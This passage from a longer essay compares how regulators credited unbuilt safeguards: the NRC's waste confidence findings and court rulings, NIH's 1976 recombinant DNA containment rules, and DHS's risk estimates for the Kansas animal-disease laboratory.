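In 1984 the NRC answered the court with five "waste confidence" findings. One, on effectiveness, was that safe disposal in a mined repository was technically feasible. Another, on implementation, was that at least one repository would be available by 2007 to 2009, the years the court had asked about. The other three were that operators would manage the waste safely in the meantime, that fuel could stay at a plant for at least 30 years after its licence expired, and that more storage would be available if needed.

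The NRC had reasons for its optimism. Congress had just passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which gave the Department of Energy a schedule, funding and a procedure for choosing sites. *Commenting on the Waste Confidence Decision* (Lochbaum, 2013) gives January 1998 as the government's first deadline for opening a repository, so the NRC had allowed about a decade for delay. The commissioners also called their decision "unavoidably in the nature of a prediction" and promised to review it at least every five years.

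| NRC decision | Expected date of a repository | Safe storage after a reactor's licensed life |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | When needed | Not assessed |
| 1984 | 2007 to 2009 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | By 2025 | At least 30 years, counted from the end of any renewed licence |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |

Between 1984 and 1990 the expected date for a repository slipped by about sixteen to eighteen years. By then Congress had told the Department of Energy to consider only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the state opposed the plan. The NRC explained in 1990, correctly, that naming a single year so far ahead would suggest a precision nobody had. It also moved its reviews from every five years to every ten, even though the prediction had become less certain. A review in 1999 made no changes.

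The NRC (2008) next proposed to expect a repository within 50 to 60 years after the end of a reactor's licensed life. In 2010 the Department of Energy tried to withdraw its application to build at Yucca Mountain, and the NRC's *Waste Confidence Decision Update* (2010) assumed that nobody would build there. The commissioners dropped the time limit but still found reasonable assurance that a repository would be available "when necessary".

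In 1977 the NRC made reactor licensing depend on its confidence that the waste could be disposed of, but it never said what would make it lose that confidence. Each time the expected date for a repository became implausible, it chose a later one and continued licensing. It eventually removed the date, so no further delay could prove wrong its finding that a repository would be available.

These findings were binding in individual cases, so someone who opposed a reactor licence could not argue at the hearing that the fuel might never leave the site.

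### What the court required in 2012

Four states, several environmental groups and the Prairie Island Indian Community, whose homeland is near the Minnesota plant, challenged the 2010 decision. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to examine and report the environmental effects of major actions but does not require them to choose the safest option. An agency must write a full environmental impact statement unless a shorter assessment shows no significant impact.

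In *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), Chief Judge Sentelle ruled for the challengers. The NRC argued that its findings did not license anything. He answered that the findings decided part of every future licence in advance, so the NRC had to examine their environmental effects.

His main argument was that an agency must consider both the probability of a harm and its consequences, and may skip the consequences only if the probability is effectively zero. "Reasonable assurance" that a repository will exist falls far short of that standard. The NRC therefore had to assess what would happen if no repository was ever built and the fuel stayed at the plants permanently. In the formula for residual risk, R(1 − p × e), the NRC had judged p to be high but had not estimated R.

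The NRC pointed to an existing table of the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, but the table was based on the assumption that there would be a repository. The NRC also complained that the analysis would be an abstract exercise. Sentelle suggested that the agency had misunderstood the task, which was to study the effects of having no repository. He wrote that the NRC "apparently has no long-term plan other than hoping" for one.

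He shared the challengers' doubts about whether the government could ever open a repository, but he did not rule on that question. The principle is therefore useful well beyond nuclear waste. A reviewer can insist on an analysis of what happens if a promised safeguard does not arrive, even if the reviewer and the developer never agree on how likely it is to arrive.

The court found two more gaps, both in the NRC's claim that fuel could wait safely for 60 years instead of 30:

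- **Leaks.** Several pools had contaminated groundwater, and the NRC relied on the negligible near-term effects on health. Sentelle replied that those leaks might have been harmless because of the particular sites or through "sheer luck", and that they revealed little about another thirty years of storage. The NRC also cited improvements that a task force had recommended. He gave them no credit because they were "thus far untested". Nor would he accept the NRC's own inspections as proof, since that amounted to arguing that pools would not leak because the NRC was on duty.
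- **Fires.** If a pool loses its water, air reaches the fuel rods and they can catch fire. The NRC had studied the probability in some depth and found it very low, but had not examined what a fire would do. The challengers wanted a full impact statement for any risk that was not remote. Sentelle rejected that too, because a severe but very unlikely harm might still add up to an insignificant risk once the agency had weighed both parts.

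The court struck down the findings and the rule based on them. In August 2012 the NRC announced that it would issue no final licences that depended on them until it had dealt with the ruling. It had not stopped issuing such licences when target dates for the repository were missed.

### The 2014 rule and its assumption about institutions

The NRC's *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014) replaced the waste confidence findings with a rule based on a full impact statement. The NRC analysed three storage periods: a short one of 60 years after a reactor's licensed life, a long one that adds 100 years in case the repository is late, and an indefinite one in case no repository ever opens. NRC staff pointed out that the rule no longer needed an expected opening date for a repository, since the analysis now included indefinite storage.

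The states and environmental groups sued again and lost. In the D.C. Circuit's *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016), the same judge wrote that the NRC had now met the law's requirements by examining the consequences of having no repository. The NRC had discussed the probability only in words, but the challengers had not shown how anyone could put a number on it. The court conceded that the figures did not describe the worst case and that the earthquake data, for example, covered only about 70% of reactor sites. But judges defer heavily to the NRC on technical matters, and the analysis had to be thorough but did not have to be perfect.

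The indefinite storage case also depends on people continuing to look after the fuel. The NRC assumed that operators would empty the pools within 60 years, that someone would replace the dry casks every 100 years, and that institutions able to do this would last forever. It acknowledged that the effects would be "catastrophic" if those institutions failed, but called the probability "remote", partly because a government was unlikely to abandon such visible sites. The D.C. Circuit found the assumption reasonable and necessary.

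The trade publication Utility Dive reported that the NRC's chairman, Allison Macfarlane, had refused to approve the impact statement unless it covered indefinite storage both with and without institutional controls. The NRC voting record also contains a proposal to better justify the assumption that these controls would continue. The draft had defended the assumption by saying that it allowed the agency to forecast impacts reliably, which is not evidence that the controls would last.

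If there is an independent 99% chance each century that somebody maintains the casks, the chance of getting through 10,000 years without a lapse is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per century, it is about 90%. A lapse need not be a disaster, because people might come back and repair the casks. But to call failure remote over such a period, the NRC needed a level of reliability that no institution has a long enough record to demonstrate, including the NRC itself, which was 41 years old when the court ruled.

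The 2014 analysis covers the case in which the repository is never built, but it assumes that another promise, perpetual care, will be fully kept. Macfarlane's request followed the logic of the 2012 ruling more closely than the analysis did, though the court upheld the analysis.

### Did the missing repository do any harm?

The best defence of the NRC is that surface storage has worked. In 1984 it predicted that a repository would open and that fuel could be stored safely until then. No repository has opened, but storage has so far been safe. Although pools have leaked, none at an American power plant has caught fire. If the NRC had stopped licensing in 1977, the country would have given up reactors to avoid a disaster that has not happened. The American Nuclear Society's *Surface storage of used nuclear fuel* adds that the controls are simple, and that people will remember how to isolate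 the fuel as long as they can read.

This is a good argument for having let the plants run, but not for the credit the NRC gave the repository, because the protection came from the pools and casks, which existed and could be inspected. The NRC could have openly based its licences on them, with an analysis of how long they would last, and the court eventually made it do roughly that.

The good record also covers very little of the period that matters. A repository is supposed to isolate waste for thousands of years, and fifty years is only 0.5% of 10,000. Even for pool fires, which could happen at any time, the record is limited evidence of safety. If American plants have gone about 3,000 site-years without a pool fire, which is a rough guess, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in a thousand per site per year. A rate at that limit would mean a fire about every 19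 years across the 54 sites that now have operating reactors. The true risk is probably far lower, but the evidence for that comes from engineering studies rather than the absence of fires.

The delay has also been expensive. Reactor owners paid fees to the Department of Energy to take their fuel away, and sued when it did not. The government had paid them $12.2 billion by the end of September 2025 (Larson 2026, *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States*). Taxpayers have therefore paid much of the cost of a safeguard that the NRC credited but other parts of the government failed to deliver.

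### Where things stand in 2026

The NRC's last forecast to give a date was for a repository by the end of 2025, and that date passed without one. Larson counts 80 sites that store nuclear waste, 26 of which no longer have a working reactor to bring in revenue. By 2048, power plants will likely hold about twice as much spent fuel as they did in 2012. Yucca Mountain remains stalled. According to Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026), the country's 95,000 metric tons of spent fuel already exceed the 70,000 tons that the law would let the site hold. The same article reports that Finland licensed the world's first permanent repository in October 2026.

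Washington is moving away from Yucca Mountain, the Nevada site. In July, Northey and Camacho (2026) reported in *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* that the White House wants Congress to change the law so that the Department of Energy can work with willing states. Nevada's senators have a bill to rule out the site permanently (Portuondo, 2026, *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*). Other bills would have the department develop shared interim storage sites, so that spent fuel could leave the plants before a repository exists.

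The department has also signed memoranda with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses". It says only that these could support work such as making fuel, reprocessing it and disposing of waste. The NRC can license new reactors even if no campus ever accepts spent fuel, because its environmental analysis already covers spent fuel that never leaves the plant.

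## Weakened bacteria in gene-splicing research, credited only after tests

In July 1977 the NRC declared its confidence in a waste repository that nobody had built. A year earlier the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, had published safety rules that covered a strain of bacteria nobody had yet developed. Animal tests would have to show that the strain was almost incapable of surviving outside a laboratory. The rules stated how much credit such a strain would receive, but scientists could not claim any until it existed and had passed the tests.

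### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

Gene splicing, which scientists call recombinant DNA research, moves genes from one species into another. In a typical experiment, a researcher joins a piece of DNA from a fly, a frog or a person to a small loop of bacterial DNA called a *plasmid*, then puts the loop into a bacterium, which copies the loop each time it divides. The plasmid is the *carrier* and the bacterium is the *host*. Some viruses can also be carriers. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, points out that the foreign DNA usually amounts to less than a thousandth of the bacterium's own, so the resulting cells are not half bacterium and half frog.

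In 1971 biologists at a summer course on Long Island heard that Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. The virus causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals, and they feared that the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* reports that one of them telephoned Berg to talk him out of the experiment, and he dropped it. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until someone had evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the spliced DNA from spreading, so a good enough safeguard could end the pause even if the hazard was still unknown.

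About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They concluded that most gene-splicing experiments could go ahead with suitable containment, but that a few should wait. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee began turning their conclusions into rules immediately afterwards. Most of those who wrote to criticise its first draft thought it too lax. NIH released the final guidelines on 23 June 1976. They bound NIH-funded scientists, and other federal agencies adopted them, but Congress never extended them to private companies.

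### Sealed rooms and feeble bacteria

The guidelines used two kinds of containment. *Physical containment* keeps organisms inside the laboratory, and NIH divided it into four levels:

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for some of the work |
| P3 | A laboratory kept at lower air pressure, so that air flows in and not out |
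| P4 | An isolated facility where staff work through glove ports in airtight cabinets and shower before leaving |

*Biological containment*, which Talbot calls a major advance to come out of Asilomar, relies on hosts and carriers that are unlikely to survive if they escape. Most of the work used *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of a common gut bacterium. Critics objected because other strains live in nearly everyone. K-12 does not usually settle in the bowel, but it can pass through alive and might transfer its plasmid to bacteria that do live there. The tests therefore had to track the inserted DNA as well as the bacterium.

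*Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* collects comments on the draft, including objections to both physical and biological containment. Peter Barton Hutt, a lawyer, thought physical containment depended too much on fallible people, so protection against any real risk had to come from biological containment. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist, doubted that biological containment would be adequate either, and stressed that nobody could recall an organism once it had spread.

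Hutt's objection is about certainty of implementation. A sealed room protects the public only if everybody in it follows the rules every day, whereas a weakened bacterium stays weak even if someone drops the flask. Most of the doubt about the bacterium concerns its effectiveness, which scientists can test in a laboratory. Some doubt about implementation remains, because staff have to use the right strain, and the draft called for them to check periodically that it still had its disabling mutations.

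### What each biological level had to show

*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) sets out three levels of biological containment for *E. coli* K-12. Singer, a biochemist, had helped raise the alarm about gene splicing in 1973.

| Level | Host and carrier | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12 with carriers that seldom move between bacteria | Existing knowledge, including studies in which people and calves swallowed the bacteria |
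| EK2 | A host, a carrier or both, weakened by genetic changes | Laboratory tests showing that the inserted DNA survives at a rate of no more than 1 in 100 million outside special laboratory conditions |
| EK3 | An EK2 system | Confirmation in animals, including humans or other primates, and in other relevant environments |

For EK2 and EK3, scientists had to submit detailed data to the advisory committee. If the committee recommended the system, the director of NIH could certify it. No one could claim credit for a system until then.

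The draft justifies the limit of 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) as "a realistic measurable entity". A laboratory could check the figure, though it was not based on an estimate of how many escapes the public could tolerate. By the same arithmetic as for the overfill switch, showing a survival rate below 1 in 100 million requires testing about 300 million bacteria and finding no survivors. A single millilitre of dense culture holds more than that. The draft also advises testing under the natural conditions most favourable to the DNA's survival.

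Singer expected a laboratory accident to involve someone swallowing a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. With 1,000 bacteria at the EK2 limit, the inserted DNA would survive in about one accident in 100,000. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so if all of it escaped, the limit would allow about 10,000 survivors. Laboratories using a certified strain therefore still had to keep spills small.

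EK3 required better evidence about the EK2 bacterium, not a weaker bacterium. The committee declined to specify the animal tests in 1976 because it thought an EK3 system was still too far off.

### Trading one safeguard for another

The guidelines assigned every permitted type of experiment a pair of levels, one physical and one biological, and sometimes offered a choice of pairs. These are some of the requirements for *E. coli* experiments in Singer's summary:

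| Source of the foreign DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Primates | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Animal viruses | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 with EK2 |
| Plant viruses | P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that do not naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1 |
| Most plants | P2 with EK1 |

Primate DNA required the strictest containment because its genes might function in people and because primate tissue might carry viruses that infect people. P3 with EK2 was enough for DNA from embryos, which is less likely to contain viruses.

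Wherever there was a choice, one step of physical containment could replace one step of biological containment, or the reverse. Nobody had shown that the steps were equal. EK2 had a numerical standard and P4 did not, so the committee relied on judgment when it treated them as interchangeable. But scientists could substitute only safeguards that had already been tested or built. For primate DNA, animal tests on an existing EK2 strain would have allowed the work to move from a P4 laboratory to a P3 one without any change to the bacterium.

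By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for certification. Primate experiments could therefore use only P4 with EK2, and few P4 laboratories existed. A scientist could not start in a P3 laboratory by promising to do the animal tests later, whereas a reactor company can get a construction permit by promising research.

Donald Brown, commenting on the draft, complained that requiring EK2 amounted to an indefinite moratorium, because no EK2 systems existed and there was no clear procedure for certifying one. He was right about the draft, but the wait was short, and by January 1977 the director had certified a weakened strain with either of two plasmids, as well as one virus carrier.

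Knowing more about the DNA itself could also lower the required containment. Researchers who purified the desired piece to at least 99% purity and showed that it contained no harmful genes could drop one step on either scale. The deductions for emergency cooling in Appendix K worked similarly.

### Experiments that no containment could unlock

NIH told scientists to defer some experiments no matter what containment they offered. These included work with genes from dangerous disease organisms or for extremely powerful toxins, transfers of drug resistance that could make a medicine useless, and any deliberate release of an altered organism into the environment. Singer acknowledges that P4 and a high level of biological containment could arguably hold most of these organisms. NIH deferred the experiments because of how much harm they could do if containment failed.

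In the formula for residual risk, R(1 − p × e), the safeguards could bring p × e close to 1, but no test could bring it to exactly 1, and if R was large enough, the remaining risk was still unacceptable. That is an argument for a prohibition in the sense used here, although NIH meant the prohibition to last only until the agency knew more. The British guidelines of the same year did not prohibit any experiment outright.

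NIH changed its rule on release while writing it. The draft would have allowed a release after controlled tests had left "no reasonable doubt of safety". Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist on the advisory committee, asked for more detail about the tests, and the director decided instead to ban releases for the time being. Biologists now face a similar choice over mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules.

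NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) gives two reasons for confidence in the experiments NIH permitted: escape was highly improbable, and an escape would probably do little or no harm. Foreign genes usually slow a bacterium's growth. In one example, an altered strain starts as 90% of a population but grows 10% more slowly than its natural rivals. With a new generation every hour, it shrinks to one in a million in a little over a week. NIH noted that some genes would have the opposite effect, such as a drug-resistance gene where antibiotics are abundant.

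In 1976 NIH considered what would happen if the safeguard failed, which a court had to order the NRC to do in 2012. NIH also admitted how little it knew, writing in the statement that confidence in the guidelines rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists" and that events might prove them wrong.

### The uncertified carrier

The first known violation came within a year. Two researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had designed a plasmid called pBR322. It was easier to use than the certified plasmids, and they reasoned that it would be less likely to pass between bacteria. In mid-January 1977 the advisory committee provisionally approved it but asked for more data before the director certified it.

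Axel Ullrich, another UCSF researcher, heard the news by telephone. He had been in the United States for only six months and apparently did not know that approval and certification were different. He used pBR322 to copy the rat gene for insulin, and a colleague used it for a growth hormone gene. On 4 February the laboratory learned that the plasmid was not certified, but it kept growing and examining the bacteria it had already made until early March. Ullrich destroyed them on 19 March, after the head of his department spoke informally to NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the work with another plasmid, which NIH certified in April, and in May UCSF announced the first copied mammalian gene without mentioning the earlier attempt.

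Tests at the University of Washington, also finished in May, showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest systems available, and the director certified it on 7 July. Ullrich's experiment with pBR322 had broken the rules, but it was safer than the permitted experiment with the plasmid he switched to.

That is a real drawback of requiring tests, but it does not show that the committee should have accepted the designers' reasoning in January. The designers turned out to be right, but nobody could have known that without the data. A committee that fully credited plausible arguments would also have fully credited those that later failed. The wait for pBR322 was less than six months.

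The episode reflects worse on enforcement. The NIH office in charge called itself "desperately understaffed", and laboratories often learned of its decisions by telephone. The committee met every three months, while several groups were racing day by day to copy the insulin gene. Neither laboratory head formally reported the violation to NIH, and the university's safety committee heard of it as a rumour. The violation became public on 30 September because a reporter for *Science* had found out. Senate hearings followed, but the investigations by NIH and the university led to no further action.

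In December 1995 a judge in a patent case found that UCSF researchers had knowingly kept using the plasmid after 4 February, and that data they published as coming from the certified plasmid had come from pBR322. An appeals court later reversed the ruling that this made the patent unenforceable. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* reported at the time of the scandal that Everett Mendelsohn, a Harvard historian of science, thought preventing a similar breach at Harvard depended entirely on scientists regulating themselves. NIH had taken far more care over whether the bacteria would work as claimed than over whether people would use the right ones.

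### How the rules loosened

Under the guidelines, containment should be highest at the start, and NIH should change it only after a substantiated change in the estimated risk or in the methods. Such a change came quickly. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. Researchers also showed that bacteria exchange genes in nature, which made the artificial combinations seem less strange.

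Curtiss changed his mind too. According to the National Library of Medicine, he had supported the original pause but later considered gene splicing in K-12 harmless and called for NIH to ease its requirements.

NIH issued revised guidelines in December 1978 that lowered containment for most experiments and exempted those NIH thought least hazardous. Under the procedure they set for further changes, anyone could propose a revision, NIH published it for comment at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public, and an official then made the final decision. NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months. By August 1982 it had exempted many more experiments and lowered containment again for most of the rest.

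Talbot, an NIH official, writes that experiments on the risks supplied part of the scientific support for these changes. The dates suggest that expert judgment supplied much of the rest, at least at first. NIH did not propose a plan for its risk assessment programme until April 1979, four months after the first big relaxation, so relaxation may not always have followed testing. Unlike the rule for certifying a bacterium, the rule for relaxing containment set no numerical standard and left the committee to decide what counted as substantiated.

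The committee's independence was also open to question. Its original members were all scientists, and one of them, Charles Thomas of Harvard, called the dangers imaginary. NIH responded by enlarging the committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to have expertise in areas such as law, public attitudes, the environment or public health.

One check by people with no stake in the research came in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for six months while a board of residents studied it. The members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

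### Was NIH too cautious?

The outcome favours the people who thought so. By 1983, Talbot writes, scientists in thousands of laboratories had produced millions of altered strains over ten years, and nobody had demonstrated a hazard. During that time, researchers had to wait for certificates and for space in the few P4 laboratories, and one researcher switched to a less safe plasmid because it had the right paperwork.

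But that record was not available in 1976, and, as with the LOFT results, it does not show whether NIH's earlier decision was reasonable at the time. Early on, the record could not even show whether the organisms were harmless, because strict containment might also have explained the absence of accidents. As NIH lowered the requirements and the number of experiments grew, the continued absence of harm became much better evidence about the organisms.

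The stronger argument for NIH's approach is that its requirements could be reversed. Congress considered 16 bills on gene splicing in 1977, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of the UCSF violation that spring might have helped a stricter one pass. He argues that an inflexible law would have been a serious error because the research has been so useful and the hazards turned out to be so small. NIH could drop a requirement within months of deciding it was unnecessary, whereas leaving out a necessary one might have released an organism that nobody could contain.

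## A Kansas animal-disease laboratory and its risk estimate

NIH could require tests of a weakened bacterium before counting it as a safeguard. A high-containment laboratory's main safeguard is the building itself, and the government has to decide whether to pay for it when only the drawings exist. The US government faced that decision over the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, a laboratory for dangerous animal diseases in Manhattan, Kansas. In 2010 and again in 2012, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) estimated the risk of a virus escaping from the laboratory, and the second estimate was about a thousand times lower.

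### Foot-and-mouth disease in cattle country

The laboratory was to replace an ageing one on Plum Island, New York, and take over its work on foot-and-mouth disease, a highly infectious viral disease of cloven-hoofed animals such as cattle and pigs. The United States has been free of the disease since 1929, and since 1937 the law has banned the live virus from the mainland unless the Secretary of Agriculture permits it. About 10% of the country's cattle live within 200 miles of Manhattan, Kansas, and the region is a hub for transporting livestock.

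DHS chose the Kansas site in January 2009. The Government Accountability Office objected that DHS had used flawed methods to estimate the risks and costs of an outbreak. According to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012), Congress then withheld the construction money until DHS had assessed the risk at that site and the council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, had reviewed the assessment.

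The National Research Council's 2010 review found that DHS had underestimated the risks, so in 2011 Congress ordered a new assessment and another review. The law, which the council reprints, withheld that year's construction money until DHS had finished half the design and submitted a revised assessment explaining how to reduce the risks significantly. Neither law made the money depend on a favourable review.

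### Two estimates, a thousandfold apart

| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What DHS estimated | An escape that starts an outbreak, by the two likeliest routes | Any accidental release of the virus, through 142 kinds of event |
| Chance over 50 years | About 70% | About 0.11% |
| Chance per year | About 1 in 42 | About 1 in 46,000 |
| Likeliest causes | Contaminated objects, and workers without respirators | Earthquakes and tornadoes |

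The yearly figure for 2010 follows from the 50-year figure. If q is the chance of an outbreak in any one year, the chance of no outbreak in 50 years is (1 − q)^50. Setting that equal to 0.30 gives a q of about 0.024, or 1 in 42.

The 2012 figure covers far more kinds of accident than the figure from the other assessment, and it includes releases that infect no animals. A like-for-like comparison would therefore widen the gap between them.

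By 2012 the architects had completed 65% of the design, and the council's committee accepted that better drawings might explain some of the fall in estimated risk. It did not say how much, but there are two reasons to think the share was small. The committee found that the 2012 assessment did not clearly reflect the design changes. The two routes that dominated the 2010 estimate also involved people and the things they carried out, which a stronger building does little to stop.

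DHS did make one change that affected those routes, by assuming that everyone who worked with infected animals would wear a respirator. Working without one had contributed about half of the 2010 risk. If respirators had removed that half completely, the yearly chance would have fallen from 1 in 42 to 1 in 84, which is still about 45% over 50 years.

The 70% was not reliable either. The 2010 reviewers thought that DHS's methods understated the risk. But the 2012 committee cited later experiments with a couple of strains of the virus, in which showering and changing clothes were enough to stop people from carrying it between animals. If that holds for other strains, the 2010 assessment overstated the danger from workers without respirators.

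### The inputs behind the 2012 figure

DHS's contractors used event trees, a standard method that the committee approved of. An event tree follows one possible accident step by step. At each step a safeguard, such as a filter or a respirator, either works or fails, and the analyst assigns a probability to failure and estimates how much virus gets past in each case. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that accident. The assessment needed hundreds of these probabilities and estimates, and the committee had four months, so it checked a sample.

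The sample included respirators, which DHS assumed would fail 2.5% of the time, citing a study of how people wore them in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. The National Research Council gives the failure rate in such real-world use as around 75% in one passage and about 25% in another, so DHS's figure was ten to thirty times too low. DHS justified its lower figure by saying that the laboratory would require masks to fit correctly, but that rule is weak evidence that they will fit, especially on people doing heavy work with cattle. DHS also had good results from controlled laboratory tests, but those did not allow for things like head movements. HSE discounts manufacturers' figures for ear protectors for much the same reason.

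Other foot-and-mouth laboratories had considered these respirators and decided they were unnecessary, so the committee doubted that the Kansas laboratory would need them. It suspected that DHS had added the requirement because the 2010 assessment had made working without them look dangerous.

The committee found similar problems elsewhere in its sample:

- **The amount of virus.** For accidents such as a spilled shipment, DHS assumed 36,000 infectious units per millilitre, relying on a 1966 paper for its choice of cell culture. The committee put typical modern cultures at 100,000 to 10 million and called DHS's figure at least 100 times too low for the most common daily procedure. That is a little strong, since the bottom of the committee's range is only about three times DHS's figure.
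- **Virus in the air.** DHS used two studies of the virus that animals breathe out and left out at least four others that had found much higher concentrations. It also did not count virus that gets into the air from urine, faeces or saliva.
- **Human error.** On at least one route, DHS assumed that the staff would make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled workers in similar laboratories, with little justification. Both the 2010 assessment and its reviewers had considered human error the most likely cause of an escape.
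- **Partial failures.** DHS treated equipment as either working perfectly or not working at all. A filter can lose some of its effect without setting off an alarm, and equipment has to stop for maintenance.

### How small errors multiply

DHS described its inputs as conservative, the engineering term for deliberately pessimistic assumptions like those in Appendix K. The committee thought many were optimistic. Because the analyst multiplies the inputs in an event tree, optimistic ones compound and can make the risk estimate much too low.

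Suppose the virus reaches a farm only if a worker makes a mistake, the worker's mask leaks, the shower leaves some virus behind and the worker then visits cattle. If an analyst gives each step a chance of 1 in 100, the estimate for the whole path is 1 in 100 million. If the true chance of each step is 1 in 10, the true chance for the path is 1 in 10,000, so the estimate is 10,000 times too low. Three such tenfold errors on the main paths would be enough to account for the whole gap between the 2010 and 2012 estimates.

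Errors multiply like this only along the same path. The mask figure and the figure for spilled virus, for example, belong to different accidents and do not combine into a single correction. Random errors would also tend to cancel out, because some inputs would be too high and others too low, but most of the errors the committee found for the laboratory's ordinary operation were in the same direction.

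Multiplying failure probabilities also assumes that the failures are independent. If an exhaust fan and its alarm each fail 1 time in 100, independent failures would coincide 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of the fan failures come from power cuts that also silence the alarm, both fail together about 1 time in 1,000. DHS treated all events as independent, and its event trees left out power supply failures. The petrol guidance requires safeguards to be independent to prevent this mistake.

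A *sensitivity analysis*, which changes one assumption at a time, such as the failure rate of the masks, and measures how much the risk estimate changes, could have shown how much these choices mattered. DHS did not do this comprehensively. According to the National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions*, DHS identified only the uncertainty from random variation between events, which leaves out the possibility that an input is wrong.

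DHS understated even the random variation in quantities such as the amount of virus. It combined a low, a middle and a high value for each quantity, with weights of 5%, 90% and 5%, a method the committee called inconsistent with the mathematics of probability. For example, if a quantity has a middle value of 1, a 5% chance of exceeding 100 and a 5% chance of falling below 0.01, DHS's weights give an average of about 5.9. If the quantity follows a lognormal distribution, which is common for values this skewed, the true average is about 50.

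A decision-maker could tell, without knowing which estimate was right, that 0.11% was too low to rely on. By Ord and colleagues' argument, someone who gave the 2010 figure only a one in ten chance of being correct, and otherwise accepted the 2012 one, should have put the risk over 50 years at about 7%.

### Too little credit for a strong building

The committee thought DHS had made the opposite mistake with natural disasters, overestimating the risk from both earthquakes and tornadoes. DHS had estimated that these were about 20 times more likely to release the virus than everything that could go wrong in ordinary work.

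Eastern Kansas has few earthquakes. DHS based its estimate on slow shaking, in which each back-and-forth movement takes a second, but a low building is more vulnerable to faster shaking. As a result, its estimate of the probability of the relevant earthquake was about 20 times too high. DHS also did not account for the strength of the proposed building, so its estimate of a release may have been too high by several orders of magnitude. The committee acknowledged that faster shaking does more damage when it occurs, and that only a proper structural analysis could determine the overall figure.

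Tornadoes are a more realistic danger in that part of Kansas, and the architects had strengthened part of the building to withstand winds of 228 mph and the debris they carry. DHS had no *fragility curve*, a graph of how likely a given amount of damage is at each wind speed. It instead assumed that no virus would escape at 228 mph and that all of it would escape once the wind reached about 260 to 280 mph, without analysing the building's strength at either speed.

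The inflated disaster estimates also made it harder to see how far DHS had lowered its estimate for ordinary work. If disasters made up 20 parts in 21 of a yearly risk of 1 in 46,000, then mistakes, leaks and contaminated clothing together made up about one in a million. In 2010 DHS had estimated the yearly risk from just two of these causes at 1 in 42, more than 20,000 times higher. Correcting only the earthquake and tornado estimates would have made the laboratory look even safer.

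Even if the two kinds of error happened to cancel out and the total came close to the truth, DHS would still have ranked the causes in the wrong order. An agency that believes this ranking will spend additional money on thicker walls when training staff might do more good.

### Plans due by opening day

The 1 in 46,000 figure is the chance that the virus escapes. The harm from an escape depends on how quickly someone notices it and how well the authorities respond, and DHS assumed safeguards for both that did not exist. It based these assumptions largely on improvements that it and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) expected to make by 2020, when the laboratory was due to open.

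In 2012 the capacity for surveillance, detection and emergency response, including the supply of vaccine, was limited or missing. State and local agencies also had gaps, and DHS assumed that they too would close them before the laboratory opened, but it gave no comprehensive timeline. The 2010 reviewers had already complained that DHS did not explain how the laboratory would rapidly detect an escape, and the 2012 committee saw no sign that the necessary capabilities were coming.

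DHS had set p, the chance that the safeguard would be in place, at 1 in the formula for residual risk. The committee warned that the risks and consequences would probably be substantially greater if the plans were not ready by the time the laboratory opened. It added that the plans needed long-term funding, which DHS could not promise on behalf of future Congresses. DHS had also not considered that the disease might spread out of control and become permanently established in the United States.

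The law also called for an assessment of the most dangerous pathogens that the laboratory would hold. For these, DHS considered only the handling of large infected animals, in effect treating everything else in the most secure rooms as free of risk.

The committee concluded that the assessment was "technically inadequate in critical respects" and an insufficient basis for judging the risks, but it did not call the laboratory unsafe. It said that the assessment was a substantial improvement on the 2010 one, that the building plans appeared sound and that the country needed this kind of research. Congress had not asked the committee to judge the site or make its own estimate, so after two assessments and two reviews there was still no risk estimate that independent experts would accept.

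### What the government built

DHS broke ground on the laboratory's utility plant in 2013 and on the main building in 2015. The building cost $1.25 billion and had its ribbon-cutting in May 2023, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026). That was three years later than the 2012 assessment had assumed. The laboratory has four biosafety levels (BSL), similar to NIH's old P1 to P4, and foot-and-mouth virus requires at least level 3.

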